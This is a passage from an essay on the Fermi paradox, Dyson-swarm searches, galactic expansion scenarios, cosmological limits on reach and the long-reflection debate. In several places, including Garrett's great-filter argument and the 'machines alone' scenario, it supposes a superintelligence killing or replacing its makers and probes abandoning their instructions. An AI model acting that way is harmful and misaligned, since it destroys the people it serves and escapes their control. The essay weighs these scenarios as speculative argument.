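| Project Hephaistos | About 5 million stars | Around a tenth of a star's light | Ten candidates, nine with signs of a background object |

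These results imply that galaxies where a civilisation uses most of the starlight are very rare, but they don't rule out large empires. For quiet galaxies without a bright central black hole, Curtis and colleagues found that a civilisation could typically be using at most 0.3% of the starlight. A galaxy like ours shines as brightly as about 30 billion Suns, so 0.3% would be the whole output of 90 million Suns. An empire with a million Dyson swarms would go undetected. It could also choose faint stars, which are more numerous and last longer than bright ones but supply little of a galaxy's light.

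A typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample is also about 270 million light-years away, so astronomers see it as it was about 270 million years ago, before there were dinosaurs on Earth.

Radio surveys support the same conclusion. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies has radio transmitters as powerful as a Type III civilisation could build. However, radio surveys could miss a civilisation that chooses not to broadcast, even though its energy use would still produce heat.

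### The Dyson-sphere candidates of 2024

Project Hephaistos looked at stars within about 1,000 light-years, roughly one in 50,000 of the Galaxy's stars. In 2024 it reported seven small red stars with excess infrared light, equal to between 7% and 17% of their total output, as if a partial Dyson swarm surrounded them. Three more candidates followed.

WISE blurs together objects within 6 to 12 arcseconds of each other at the relevant wavelengths, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star could produce the same infrared excess. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the infrared glow was centred on each star and searched older images for other objects. They found strong signs of a background object for candidates B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E,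 F, H and J. Radio observations had already traced the excess from G to a distant galaxy with an active black hole. Only candidates D and I showed no sign of a background object.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star accounted for the extra infrared. A swarm would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small to separate from its star. Candidate I is now the only one with no sign of contamination, but D had also shown none until Webb observed it.

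The 2024 team had expected few such coincidences. The chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star was about 12 in a million, and the team applied it only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives between two and three cases. But a background galaxy could be why WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. Applied to all 5 million stars, the same chance gives 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, because other checks would have rejected many of these cases. Even so, a search this large could easily produce seven false alarms.

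### Garrett's argument that AI is the filter

Michael Garrett, one of the astronomers who checked the candidates, has proposed that superintelligence explains the absence of visible civilisations. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) begins with a version of the timing claim. Garrett argues that AI depends mostly on computation and improves quickly, while space travel is constrained by energy, materials and a hostile environment. Superintelligence could therefore arrive within decades, but a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets might take many decades or centuries.

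In the meantime, a single disaster could kill the whole species. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance and release a deadly virus. Garrett expects other species to develop the two technologies in the same order and die out in the same way, so he estimates that technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years.

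He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the Galaxy are sending radio signals at any time:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction with planets, and n_e the number of suitable planets around each of those stars. Their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three terms are the fractions of suitable planets that produce life, then intelligence, then technology. Astronomers often assume that these multiply to about 0.1, though biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. L is the lifetime of a civilisation in years. With the optimistic values, N is 0.01 × L, so if civilisations last 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy has only one or two of them, and radio astronomers would expect to hear nothing.

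The argument generalises from Earth alone. On a planet with weaker gravity, a species could reach orbit with much smaller rockets and might settle a second planet before it had good computers. Garrett also expects that if disaster struck one planet, people on the others would survive and learn from it, but a superintelligence able to travel between planets might not leave any survivors.

A more serious objection is that if a superintelligence kills its makers, the planet still has a technical civilisation, and one that needs no food or air. It could build swarms and launch probes more easily than its makers could. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes this reply to Garrett, arguing that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and self-running industry would not send out at least a few quiet probes or archives.

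Garrett says that machine civilisations would be especially well adapted to space and might spread throughout the Galaxy. He treats the absence of visible ones as further evidence for a filter. But he set out to explain that absence, and the death of the biological species does not explain it.

By his own figures, the filter would have to be extremely reliable. At a rate of 0.01 a year, the Galaxy produces one new technical civilisation every century, or 20 million in two billion years. A probe travelling at half the speed of light can cross the Galaxy in 200,000 years, so nearly all of them would have had time to fill it with machines. For a 50% chance that none did, each civilisation's chance of filling it could be only about one in 29 million.

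Garrett therefore needs to add that the machines almost always die too, or stay where nobody can see them. A nuclear war started by AI weapons would destroy both the machines and their makers. An AI might also be clever enough to kill its makers but unable to keep the power stations running without them. These endings are plausible in some cases, but it is hard to believe that one of them happened in all 20 million. If the machines survive but stay hidden, the silence no longer shows that technical civilisations are short-lived.

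He could instead accept the biologists' lower figures. If technical species were a million times rarer, the Galaxy would have produced about 20 in two billion years, and a filter that stopped 97% of them would give an even chance of silence. But the rarity of intelligent life would then explain most of the silence, and AI a small part of it.

### If intelligent life is very rare

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that there was never a strong reason to expect other civilisations. People usually put a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation, which hides how uncertain the terms are. In one of the paper's examples, the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100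 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy seem almost impossible. Drawing each factor at random from its full range leaves the galaxy empty about 21% of the time, because a few very low values can make the product tiny.

Estimates of how common civilisations are remain very uncertain, especially because we know so little about how life begins. After accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilisations, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at 53% to 99.6%, and alone in the observable universe at 39% to 85%. These ranges reflect how little we know, since nobody has measured how rare life is.

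This explanation is the most encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a galactic empire, because it doesn't assume that such empires are impossible or that disaster strikes every species that tries to build one. Humans or their machines could be the first to succeed, with millions of unclaimed galaxies to expand into.

### If other empires have not reached us yet

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and three colleagues propose that expanding civilisations exist but are still far away. The paper calls these civilisations "loud", though most people now call them "grabby". They spread at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new species from arising there.

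The argument starts from how early humans seem to have appeared. If intelligent life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most intelligent species should appear around them in the far future. Hanson and his colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should arise after today, unless there were fewer than three of these steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. They suggest that humans are early because grabby civilisations will fill the universe, and any species that arises independently has to do so before then.

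They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. To explain why we don't see them, the model needs them to expand very fast. Ignoring the expansion of space, the warning time is:

Warning = light's travel time × (speed of light ÷ expansion speed − 1)

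If a civilisation started a billion light-years away and expanded at half the speed of light, we would see it for a billion years before it reached us. At 99% of light speed, we would see it for only about ten million years, so a species is unlikely to be looking during that period.

On this view, galactic empires are normal and ours would eventually have neighbours. The estimates depend on the number of hard steps, which is inferred from the timing of events in Earth's history, and on the assumption that our early arrival needs explaining. If small stars are bad places for life, our arrival may be much less surprising.

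### If civilisations stay at home, hide or sleep

The compact civilisations that Ćirković and Smart describe would allow interplanetary empires but not galactic ones. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that every group in every civilisation would choose to stay compact. Criminals or persecuted minorities might launch probes just to escape. To prevent this, a government that didn't want more territory might send police probes to every galaxy first.

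An empire that relied on police probes could be almost invisible. One early civilisation could have filled our region with probes that watch and wait, and it would have needed to make that choice only once. Armstrong and Sandberg think their calculation does little to weaken this explanation for the absence of visible civilisations. If it is right, a human empire could expand only as far as the existing one allowed.

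Another possibility is that machines never last long enough to travel between stars, or can never copy themselves reliably. People could still build an empire around the Sun, but no species could build one across the Galaxy. The limit would have to hold for every technology any species ever invented.

In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*. Aestivation means sleeping through a hot season. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the background temperature of space will fall from 2.7 K now to around 10^-30 K in the very distant future. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could do about 10^30 times as much computing with it as it could now. It might therefore settle a large region early, leave guards and go dormant.

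Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel (2019) replied in a comment on the paper that waiting brings no such gain. Erasing information produces disorder, and the original argument assumes that a computer can get rid of it only by heating the background of space. But a computer can instead transfer disorder to the abundant matter in today's universe that is far from its most disordered state. It can transfer one bit for each bit it erases, and a colder background does not improve that rate. Aliens would therefore lose nothing by using these resources now. Even aliens that chose to wait would probably want to stop the stars from wasting their fuel, yet astronomers see stars burning everywhere.

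The hypothesis might still hold if civilisations had some other reason to wait. In that case, their empires would already exist, and these civilisations might object if we started dismantling planets.

### What one silent sky can settle

The absence of visible civilisations is strong evidence against theories that predict a crowded, visible sky, but it doesn't help distinguish between theories that all predict silence. Suppose somebody initially assigns a 50% chance to visible empires being common, 40% to intelligent life being very rare and 10% to every civilisation staying compact. If a silent sky has a 1% chance under the first theory and is certain under the other two, observing one lowers the probability of the first to about 1% and raises the others to about 79% and 20%. Rare life remains four times as likely as compact civilisations.

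The fact that nobody has taken over the Earth is weaker evidence still. Even if grabby civilisations had taken most planets, anyone wondering about it would live on one they had missed. Surveys of distant galaxies mostly avoid this problem, but they show those galaxies only as they were long ago and cannot yet detect modest empires.

The absence of visible civilisations also gives almost no evidence about whether AI or space settlement comes first. To explain the absence, Garrett assumes that AI comes first, so he cannot use the absence to confirm that assumption. Astronomers would see the same sky if species usually settled a few planets and died out before building a superintelligence.

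Evidence about how easily life begins could help more. Finding microbes on Mars, even extinct ones, would make a filter at the origin of life seem less likely and a later one more likely, provided explorers could show that the microbes had not travelled between the planets on a meteorite. The later filter could still lie between microbes and intelligence.

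## Long-run scenarios for expansion and intelligence

In *Long-term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Seth Baum and 13 colleagues, including Armstrong, Hanson, Sandberg and Torres, focused on four classes of future. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays roughly as it is, while in a catastrophe trajectory, a disaster seriously harms it. In a technological transformation trajectory, technology changes its course radically, and in an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond the Earth. They thought the status quo was unlikely to last into the distant future.

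These classes overlap. A superintelligence that launched probes would bring about a technological transformation and then an astronomical trajectory. People who settled Mars and later built a superintelligence would go through these in the opposite order. The astronomical class includes both a Galaxy full of people and a Galaxy full of machines whose makers are extinct. Four questions distinguish these cases: whether superintelligence or settlement comes first, who controls the expansion, whether it spreads or stays compact, and whether people take part.

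Two answers to each question would give 16 combinations, but many would look alike. The six scenarios below cover most of the range.

| Scenario | What comes first | Who is in control | How far it spreads | Whether people take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected people | Superintelligence | Machines, or whoever directs them | Other galaxies | Yes, as passengers or residents |
| Machines alone | Superintelligence | Machines | Other galaxies | No |
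| Human settlers | Settlement | Human governments | Planets, then nearby stars | Yes, and they are in charge |
| Compact civilisation | Either | One power, or everyone under a binding agreement | The solar system | Possibly |
| Rival powers | Probably superintelligence | Many independent powers | The Galaxy | In some places |
| Collapse or confinement | Possibly neither | Nobody, or a world government | The Earth | Only if they survive |

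### People travel with the machines or live under their protection

This scenario needs a superintelligence that wants people to do well, or that obeys somebody who does. If mid-range forecasts are right, it could begin in the 2030s or 2040s. A Dyson swarm might follow within a few centuries, and probes travelling at half the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in about 200,000 years, not counting stops.

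A ship travelling between groups of galaxies would have to keep working for millions of years, and Ord (2021) suggests in *The Edges of Our Universe* that such trips would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Machines could instead carry instructions for growing people at the destination, or copies of human minds, though nobody knows how to make such copies. If a mind takes up 10^15 bits, the minds of all eight billion people alive today would take up about 10^24 bytes. Stored as densely as DNA stores information, that data would weigh roughly ten kilograms.

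Most people might never travel. JordanStone considers a future with "people flourishing inside virtual worlds maintained by machines" and unable to affect anything outside them. Digital people would need less energy than people with bodies, and they could not start a dangerous physics experiment. JordanStone thinks this could be close to the best possible future if digital minds can have experiences, which the philosopher David Pearce denies.

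The arrangement would end if the machines' aims changed or a more powerful rival defeated them, and the people they protected could do nothing about either.

### Machines expand without people

This scenario could start almost the same way, except that the superintelligence would have no reason to keep people alive. It might kill them, as Hassabis feared when he talked to Musk about Mars, or people might dwindle over several centuries while the machines carried on. Torres thinks biological humans could never settle Mars anyway, and Garrett thinks machines would be especially well adapted to space. Leaving people out would speed up the first settlements, which would not need farms or breathable air. It would hardly change the time it takes to cross the Galaxy, because most of that time is spent travelling.

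JordanStone also describes a gentler version, in which people stay around the Sun and send machines to other stars to gather energy or to produce happiness directly. The other stars would have no independent inhabitants who could threaten anyone. But it would be hard to build machines that are clever enough to run a star system for millions of years and never develop aims of their own.

A machine civilisation would be most fragile at the beginning, when it might not yet be able to maintain its own power stations. Once it had spread to thousands of stars, ordinary accidents could no longer destroy it. Its rise would be a tragedy for the people it replaced. Whether it would be a wider tragedy depends partly on whether the machines are conscious, because if they aren't, their enormous industry would benefit nobody.

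### People settle the planets first

People could settle the planets before building superintelligence if governments restrained AI research for long enough, or if the research stalled, as it might if LeCun is right about language models. In 2007, Vinge described a future like this, in which the software never works and people slowly spread through the solar system.

The generous guess used earlier gives a self-sufficient city even odds of existing by 2076. If it had a million people then and grew by 2% a year, it would reach a billion in about 350 years, so the solar system would be well populated by the 2420s. A ship that left then at 1% of light speed would reach the nearest star in the 2840s, and crossing the Galaxy would take at least ten million years.

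A lasting human empire requires that nobody build a superintelligence in all that time. If the chance of somebody succeeding were only one in 1,000 each century, there would be even odds of it happening within about 69,000 years. By then, settlers moving at 1% of light speed would have covered less than a hundredth of the Galaxy's width. Unless superintelligence is impossible, a human empire is therefore probably a stage that leads to one of the other scenarios, though it could last more than ten times as long as recorded history.

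### A compact civilisation around the Sun

A civilisation could also build its swarm within a few centuries and stop there. Ćirković's city-state and Smart's inward turn are both versions of this. Either people or machines could start it, but somebody would have to keep every dissatisfied group from leaving.

JordanStone doesn't consider staying in the solar system a serious option, because it gives up nearly all the resources of the universe. But he accepts that a wiser civilisation might see spreading to other stars as outdated or immoral. He compares this with Antarctica, where countries once expected to mine and claim territory but now protect wildlife and do research. The comparison is encouraging, although Antarctica is easier to leave alone because mining there would be so expensive.

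Such a civilisation would not have to end with the Sun, which will run short of hydrogen in its core in about five billion years. Its engineers could take hydrogen out of the Sun and fuse it more slowly. Fusing all of it would release roughly 9 × 10^44 joules, enough to last some 70 trillion years at a thousandth of the Sun's present output. The civilisation is more likely to end because one group slips away and multiplies, or because an expanding civilisation arrives from elsewhere.

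### Rival powers divide the Galaxy

If several powers acquired self-replicating machines at about the same time, none might gain a decisive lead in the solar system. They could begin launching probes within a few centuries and settle most of the Galaxy in 200,000 to tens of millions of years, depending on the probes' speed. Hanson predicted that colonists would compete along the frontier if nobody coordinated the expansion, and Deudney and Torres warned about the wars that might follow.

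If defenders have the advantage, the division could last until the stars burn out, many trillions of years from now. It could end much sooner if one of the powers triggered a disaster that nobody can defend against, such as vacuum collapse. To prevent this, JordanStone suggests capping each power's resources below the amount needed to start such a disaster. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else would hold the others to this cap.

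The limit would work only if these disasters take a great deal of energy. If one star's output were enough to cause one, every settled system would already exceed the limit. Two powers could also each stay within the limit and then combine their energy. The enforcer might become corrupt, or cause the disaster itself. It would also have to be nearly everywhere to learn of violations in time.

JordanStone considers having the powers police one another instead, but expects that with billions of civilisations, a few would often decide to ignore the rule. Jacob Watts proposes a monitoring system inside every settlement that raises the alarm about dangerous projects and deletes all other data it collects. That might be less oppressive than an enforcer with warships, but every settlement would need it from the start.

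### Collapse or permanent confinement to Earth

A nuclear war, an engineered disease or a badly designed AI could end civilisation in any decade. If anyone survived, the collapse would probably not be permanent. People took roughly 10,000 years to get from the first farms to the first rockets, and the Earth should stay habitable for around a billion more years, long enough to repeat that progress 100,000 times. Survivors would have little easily accessible coal or oil, which might make industry much harder to rebuild, but they could recover plenty of metal from the ruins.

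Confinement without a collapse would need someone to enforce it. A world government could forbid launches and use loyal machines to make the ban permanent, or alien probes might already be in place to stop us. Nobody mentioned so far recommends permanent confinement. Torres comes closest, advising people to delay space settlement for as long as possible. As the Sun brightens, people confined to Earth for any reason would eventually have to leave or die.

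### Which galaxies people or machines could still reach

Known physics limits even the most ambitious scenarios, whatever technology is available. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and in the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up. Even light that leaves Earth today will never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

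The affectable universe loses about three galaxies every year, as they pass beyond the reach of anything sent from here. That sounds terrible, but it is only about one part in five billion. The table uses Ord's estimates to show how much would remain after longer delays:

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
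| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only our own group of 55 |

The percentages are much the same for any speed of 2% of light speed or more, but the number of galaxies within reach depends strongly on speed. The distance a ship can cover is proportional to its speed, so the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed. A ship could reach an eighth of the 20 billion galaxies at half the speed of light, and a thousandth of them at a tenth of the speed of light.

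Armstrong and Sandberg's count at half the speed of light was much lower, at 116 million galaxies. Part of the difference is probably that their probes coast. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, and Ord says this can reduce its range by up to half. Ord's figures assume a ship keeps up its speed, for example by stopping to relaunch along the way.

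Speed matters so much that waiting for better ships would usually be worthwhile. If a century's delay raised the speed from 50% to 51% of light speed, the higher speed would bring 6% more galaxies within reach, while the delay would put 0.000002% out of reach. Unlike Kennedy's travellers, a civilisation with these aims would hardly need to worry about leaving late.

The expansion of the universe also limits how long anyone could stay in control. A probe can send back a report only if it travels no more than half the maximum distance, so seven-eighths of the galaxies that a civilisation could settle would never be able to send a message back. After about 150 billion years, even neighbouring groups of galaxies would lose contact with one another. Ord points out that this would have advantages, because a disaster in one group could no longer spread to the rest and each settlement could have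 more freedom without endangering the others.

Even the most successful civilisation would probably come to an end. Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, concluded that eternal life is implausible in any universe, and that every civilisation has a finite lifetime if expansion keeps accelerating. They added that this may interest philosophers more than practical planners, since the deaths of stars would cause trouble much earlier. All these limits depend on the standard model of cosmology. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on this model, and he would have to redo his analysis if expansion were not accelerating.

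### Millidge's timetable

In 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to write a single timetable for the whole future. He warns that it is extremely speculative and that he is not a physicist.

| Time from now | What happens |
|---|---|
| A few hundred to 100,000 years | Builders complete a Dyson swarm and start launching probes |
| 1 to 2 billion years | Machines finish settling our own group of galaxies |
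| 2 to 20 billion years | Machines in other galaxies beam energy home |
| 20 billion to 1 trillion years | Most activity stops while space gets colder |
| 10^12 to 10^32 years | The civilisation slowly uses up its energy |
| 10^32 to 10^35 years | Ordinary matter decays, if protons do |

His probes are much heavier than Armstrong and Sandberg's, at about 50 tonnes each, most of it shielding. He would launch up to a trillion of them at 90% of the speed of light. This would take at least 6 × 10^33 joules, about six months of the Sun's output, which a civilisation with a swarm could supply. To slow down, each probe would spread a large magnetic field that pushes against the thin gas around the target galaxy. It would then need a rocket only to shed its remaining speed. This would avoid the enormous rockets in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, if the superconducting coils can still work after billions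 of years in space.

The most unusual part of the plan is bringing energy back. Machines in the nearer galaxies would feed stars into spinning black holes, which could in theory turn up to 42% of the matter's mass into energy, compared with less than 1% for fusion. The machines would send the energy home as light. Millidge thinks this would be practical out to about five billion light-years, which is only about 3% of the affectable universe by volume.

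The home civilisation would have to decide where to build the receivers billions of years in advance, and trust the distant machines to aim at the right places. It would also have to spread out its energy stores, because 10^66 joules, Millidge's upper estimate, would collapse into a black hole if held in a space the size of our Galaxy.

The long wait for colder space is doubtful because, as Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argued, a civilisation can already get rid of disorder without waiting. An even bigger assumption is that the probes will follow their instructions the whole time. Millidge assumes that people solve this problem before launching anything. If they didn't, the probes could produce any of the scenarios in which people lose control.

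### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

Losing three galaxies a year is a tiny proportion, but it could still mean an unimaginable number of lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large cluster of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it has 10^13 stars, that each could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17:

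People alive at once = 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each simulated person lived for a century, delaying space colonization by a century would prevent 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 every second. Bostrom's more cautious estimate assumes no simulated people, only ten billion biological humans around each star, and delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of never settling space matters more than settling it quickly, even though this argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can probably change the date of settlement only by years or decades, whereas failing to settle at all would lose everything. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His figure follows even if the resources last only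 a billion years, since one percent of that is ten million.

Ord's figures allow a similar calculation based on reachable galaxies. For small changes:

Delay worth accepting = proportional gain in the chance of success × 5 billion years

Raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% is a proportional gain of 2%, which would justify waiting about 100 million years. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use Bostrom's title to mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, although he used it for the loss from delay.

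These calculations assume that the future lives would be good, that twice as many good lives are twice as valuable, and that it matters little when people live. Torres, who expects settlement to cause terrible wars, would reject the first assumption. Others think we have no duty to create happy people, however many there could be.

Bostrom accepted that speed matters more on a view that counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced technology could save everybody still alive when it arrived, each year of delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of today's eight billion people on average, which would justify a delay of only about 16 months. Bostrom's figure was ten million years, mostly because his calculation also counted people who might exist in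 the future.

### The long reflection

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have argued for a "long reflection" on the grounds that little is lost by waiting. People would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then spend a long time working out what is worth doing, and only after that make irreversible decisions such as settling other stars. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste" because the proportion of galaxies lost each year is small.

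*Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects proposed lengths for the long reflection, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. In another interview, quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, MacAskill imagined tens of thousands of years without moving to the stars. A reflection of 10,000 years would put about 30,000 galaxies out of reach, or 0.0002% of those reachable now.

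The case for reflection depends on how often people have been wrong about morality. Slave owners who had launched self-replicating probes might have spread slavery to millions of worlds, and today's societies are probably making moral mistakes of their own. In a passage reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the Global Priorities Institute gave spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might deserve a long reflection. But it left open whether such a reflection would be justified and how anyone could carry it out.

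Hanson thinks that a long reflection would require a world government. Many irreversible changes happen without anyone deciding on them, as millions of small choices add up over a few decades. Stopping this for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war. People might also get used to a static society and come to prefer it. If ending the reflection needed a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal and the reflection might never end, which would permanently confine a civilization that had planned to settle the stars.

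Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, makes a similar criticism. In passages that Hanson quotes, he argues that people would have to give up short-term gains and that only authoritarian institutions could make them do so. He also doubts that people can solve moral philosophy by thinking in a vacuum, and asks why they would ever want to stop if they could work together on philosophy for 10,000 years.

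Ord had tried to avoid an all-powerful state. In the text that Hanson quotes, he warns that such a state could permanently lock in bad values, and he guesses that the bare minimum of binding international rules would make people safer. But even a minimal rule against launching probes would have to last. If the chance of somebody breaking it were 1% each century, a 10,000-year period of reflection would have a 37% chance of reaching its end. For the rule to have even odds of lasting a million years, the chance of somebody breaking it would have to be below about one in 14,000 per century.

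Rivals would also have a strong reason to break the rule early. If humanity as a whole waited a year, it would lose one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies. But in a race to build a swarm, a power that waited a year could end up with only a third as much machinery as its rival. No country could therefore safely undertake a long reflection alone, however strongly it agreed with Ord.

The proposal looks more realistic if it covers only launches to other stars. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider especially important actions. Under such a limit, they could still settle the planets, cure diseases and change their societies. Monitoring could also be feasible. To reach 90% of light speed at 300 times the acceleration of gravity, one of Millidge's launchers would have to be about 260 times as long as the distance from Earth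 to the Sun. He concludes that nobody could build these secretly in the solar system, though hiding them would be much easier once there were settlements around other stars. Launchers for 30-gram probes might also be harder to spot.

Superintelligence could make the reflection much shorter. Minds running 1,000 times faster than people could do 10,000 years of thinking in ten, much closer to the length of an ordinary treaty negotiation. It would then be hard to decide whether to accept the answer, because people might be unable to follow the reasoning. Longer thinking would also not necessarily correct bad values that the machines started with, so their designers would have made some of the most important moral choices before the reflection began.

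MacAskill has since broadened his proposal to an intermediate goal he calls "viatopia", of which the long reflection is only one version. In the Forethought essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence although almost nobody has described a good society to follow it. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which tries to work out the ideal society first and then aims for it.

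A less ambitious goal would still require an agreement, but it could make one easier to reach. For example, governments could ban interstellar launches for 50 years and decide in advance what would happen if they had not agreed on a plan by then. If the ban continued by default, anyone who preferred to stay at home could block a plan forever, but if it expired, anyone who wanted to leave could refuse every compromise and wait. As a compromise, each power could be allowed to launch to a limited share of nearby stars when the ban ended, which would give both sides something to lose by refusing to negotiate.
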